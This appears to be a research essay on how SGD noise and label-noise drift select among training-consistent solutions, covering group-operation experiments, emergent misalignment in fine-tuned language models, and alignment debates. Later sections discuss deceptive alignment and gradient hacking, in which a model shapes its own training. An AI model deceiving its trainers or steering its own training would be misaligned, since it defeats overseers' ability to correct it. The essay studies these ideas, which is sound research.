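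Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices and trained those instead. The network could still compute the same functions, but the weights now shrank to zero under both kinds of noise. They saw a similar collapse in networks with ReLU units. Their theory assumes that SGD minimises the same function as in Xu and colleagues' work. It does not prove that SGD reaches the predicted end points, and its predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied along different directions.

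Such a change also affects the two-parameter example, and there it changes behaviour. Replacing the squares with ordinary weights gives $f=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$, whose sharpness is the same everywhere, so label noise causes no drift. Replacing them with cubes makes the flattest fit a mixture, with 80% of the output from $z_1$ and 20% from $z_2$. All three versions can represent both goals, but label noise has a different effect in each. So to predict which goal has the lower sharpness, we would need to know how the network represents each one.

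The noise in SGD can also favour solutions whose gradients differ less between examples. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a problem with two minima, one of which exists only because the training sample contains unusual examples. That minimum is deeper and broader in the training loss, yet SGD converges to the other one, which generalises better and has less variable gradients. The paper compares SGD with full-batch descent and with added Gaussian noise, and attributes the result to noise that depends on the data.

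This is encouraging for misleading patterns that come from a few odd examples, since those examples conflict with the rest. It is much weaker evidence about CoinRun. If the coin is at the end of every training level, every example is consistent with the goal "reach the end of the level", so differences between examples would not obviously push SGD away from that goal.

### Experiments in which several rules fit

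Group operations provide a clean way to test what networks learn from ambiguous training data. A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The rules of two groups of the same size can agree on some pairs and disagree on others. In one set of experiments, researchers trained small networks only on the pairs for which two rules agreed, then used the remaining pairs to test which rule, if either, each network had learned.

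For one choice of groups with 120 elements each, the rules agreed on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs. Out of 100 networks, about four learned the first rule, six learned the second, and the rest learned neither in full. The researchers also trained 10,000 networks on two smaller groups with 24 elements each. Of these, 6.5% learned one rule in full and 0.5% learned the other.

These runs used full-batch gradient descent and differed only in their random starting parameters, so minibatch noise did not affect which rule a network learned. The researchers also changed the weights slightly at various points during training, then resumed training. A network's eventual rule became hard to change some time after the start, but well before it was visible in the network's answers to test pairs. This resembles the early commitment found in image classifiers.

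Networks that learned the more common rule tended to have smaller weights, lower training loss and a lower learning coefficient, a measure of flatness from singular learning theory. This fits the idea that training is more likely to reach simpler or flatter solutions. But training loss and learning coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment could not separate their effects, and many networks with low values of both had learned neither rule.

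A further experiment comes closer to testing movement along the zero-loss set. The researchers first trained networks on unambiguous data until they had learned one of the 120-element groups, then continued training them only on the pairs shared with the other group. About 7% of the networks partly forgot the original rule while remaining perfect on the shared pairs, and a few of these later recovered it. When the two groups swapped roles, 8% forgot. So continued training on ambiguous data can change what a network does on other pairs, although most of these networks kept their rule. Training involved no random sampling, so something other than noise-driven drift must have caused the change.

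A network's architecture can matter more than the details of its training run. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* uses a classification task that a model can solve either by counting symbols or by following their hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, whereas transformers learned different rules depending on the random seed and the training settings.

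### Has anyone varied the noise and measured the goal?

No published study appears to have kept a network at zero training loss, varied the noise, and measured which of several training-consistent goals the network then followed. Damian and colleagues varied the noise in a network that already fitted its data, but measured sharpness and test accuracy. The experiments with ambiguous rules measured what the network had learned, but did not vary the noise after the network had fitted its data.

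The closest study is *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). One of its datasets shows two handwritten digits side by side. The dim digit on the left always matches the label, while the bright digit on the right matches it in 97.5% of training images and is uninformative in the test images. Networks trained with higher learning rates were more accurate on the test images. An analysis of which pixels influenced the predictions confirmed that these networks relied more on the dim digit.

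This is the same direction as in the two-parameter example, from the stronger signal to the fainter one. However, the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues propose depends on the 2.5% of images in which the digits disagree. Networks learn the bright digit first and get those images wrong. A high learning rate makes the outputs grow quickly, so the wrong predictions become very confident, and under cross-entropy a confident mistake has a much higher loss than an uncertain one. If a two-class network favours its chosen class by an output of 5, as in the earlier estimate, the loss is about 5.007 for each mistake and 0.007 for each correct answer. The 2.5% of images that the network gets wrong then account for about 95% of the total loss, so they dominate training.

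Across the datasets tested, accuracy on the unbiased test images correlated strongly with the conflicting images' peak share of the loss during training, which supports this account. With a low learning rate the pressure is weaker, and a network can keep using the bright digit while it memorises the exceptions.

Most of these networks stopped training when they reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so there was no long period of drift afterwards. The mechanism also depends on images in which the two digits conflict, so it would not work if they always agreed. Barsbey and colleagues also varied batch size and momentum, added explicit penalties on the weights, and tried a form of sharpness-aware minimisation. High learning rates matched or beat these alternatives at producing networks that were at once accurate on unbiased data, reliant on the right feature and easy to compress. Changing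 the learning rate affects much more than the strength of the noise, so we cannot tell even from this result how much the noise contributed.

### Narrow and general solutions in language models

A similar ambiguity arises on a larger scale in fine-tuned language models. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A model trained on the financial advice could fit that data by giving bad advice only about money, which leaves the question of why training so often selects the general behaviour.

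A network may end up with the general solution because that solution is easier to find and harder to disturb. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues that reached this conclusion using measures of efficiency and stability. If the stable solution is also flat, drift could help explain why models end up there. But if the solution is easy to reach from the start, no later drift is necessary.

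Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for alternative solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. If a schedule had led to a narrower solution, some run should have had a lower training loss than another but behaved better on general questions. They recorded the largest gap in behaviour between any such pair of runs.

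The gap shrank steadily as they used more test questions, roughly following a power law, so most of the apparent differences came from having too few questions. They found no schedule that gave a clearly less misaligned model at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of their runs, the further the training loss fell, the more misaligned the model became.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that all produce broad misalignment. The search for alternatives covered one model and one dataset. It also used cross-entropy loss and changed the learning rate during the fit itself, so it does not isolate drift. Still, if modest changes in training dynamics could easily switch a model to the narrow solution, the search had a reasonable chance of finding that solution.

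The behaviour is hard to measure, which limits what such comparisons can establish. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths were similar, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reason for such broad generalisation is still contested, and that using a different judge or threshold can substantially change the scores for the same outputs. An experiment on noise would have to rule out these effects before attributing a change in goals to drift.

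### What alignment researchers have said

John Wentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, argued that SGD tends to move towards parameters where the gradient varies little between samples. Wentworth compared it to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. In the warm region, the water molecules kick the grain around more, so it soon leaves. In the cool region it moves less and stays longer. For one sample per step, with $\ell$ the loss on that sample, Wentworth's formula for the resulting drift is

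$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla\cdot\operatorname{Var}[\nabla\ell],$$

where each training step takes time $\eta$. At a perfect fit with label noise, the part of this expression that lies along the zero-loss set works out to $-\tfrac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}\nabla_T\operatorname{tr}H$. This is the same drift towards low sharpness as before, including the constant. With minibatch noise alone, the expression is zero there.

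Steven Byrnes objected that random motion does not always collect where movement is slow. Air molecules have trouble getting out of the gaps in a pile of rocks, but they have equal trouble getting in, so the air is no denser there. Wentworth replied with a random walk between numbered states. If the walker leaves state $k$ at rate $\lambda_k$ and is equally likely to go up or down, then in the long run the probabilities satisfy

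$$p_k\lambda_k=p_{k-1}\lambda_{k-1},$$

so the walker spends more time in states that it leaves slowly. The rocks are different because they slow entry as well as exit.

Byrnes found this explanation convincing for temperature differences. Byrnes had also wondered whether it mattered if the size of a random step depended on where the step began or where it ended. It does matter, and in SGD the size depends on where the step begins, as in Wentworth's version, because SGD computes each gradient at the parameters it is about to leave. The exchange therefore supports the claim that a bias exists, but not any particular view of which goals it favours. Wentworth had little evidence about which goals those were and suspected only that the bias might lead to modular networks.

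Another commenter, adamShimi, connected the argument to *gradient hacking*, in which a model influences its own training. If a model could make its gradient nearly the same on every sample, a bias towards low gradient variance might favour it. This is speculative, and at a perfect fit to noiseless labels the variance is already zero.

Wentworth's other essay from 2021, *How To Think About Overparameterized Models*, attributes the solution a network reaches to its initial parameters rather than to noise, citing the observation that the parameters of large networks change very little during training. If they change little enough, the network stays in the kernel regime, where the drift is weak. In the two-parameter example, this account is right after 200 steps, when the starting values and signal strengths explain the network's solution. After 60,000 steps, label noise explains it.

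Pope accepts in a review that SGD has real biases, including a tendency towards flatter regions that comes from both its noise and its finite steps. It is hard to connect such biases with the properties that matter for alignment. One branch of the theory can rank functions by how easily a network learns them, and we can easily tell which of these functions vary rapidly. As Pope points out, it is much harder to tell how far learning one of them would incline a network towards a value such as liking geese, or towards deception. Similarly, nobody has a general way to calculate the sharpness of a goal, although we can calculate it for a particular network.

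In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger asks which kind of model training would produce if several kinds behaved identically on all the training data. Hubinger's main concern is a *deceptively aligned* model, which behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other aim later. The answer depends partly on *path dependence*, which is high if separate training runs can end with very different models because of what happened along the way, and low if similar runs reach essentially the same solution regardless of their early history. Hubinger cites the varied behaviour of fine-tuned copies of BERT as evidence for high path dependence, and grokking and the Bayesian results of Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low. Hubinger leans slightly towards low but considers both plausible.

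Hubinger suggests that path dependence is low because training can reach the whole manifold of lowest-loss solutions and then end at the simplest one. Drift is one process that might do this. In the two-parameter example, SGD with label noise leads to $z_1$ from almost every starting point, so the starting values hardly affect the outcome. In the four-parameter model with two equally strong signals, however, the final mixture depends on the starting values. With Adam, the outcome depends on whether $z_1$ supplies more or less than a third of the output when the drift begins.

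Even where the drift removes the influence of a network's history, the network need not end up with the simplest goal or the intended one. Wen and colleagues found that a network that memorises its data can be just as flat as one that has learned the rule. Hubinger's comparison between a deceptive model and an aligned one is harder still, because both may represent the intended goal in detail and differ only in whether they pursue it for its own sake. Drift towards lower sharpness could favour either model, and no existing measurement shows which.
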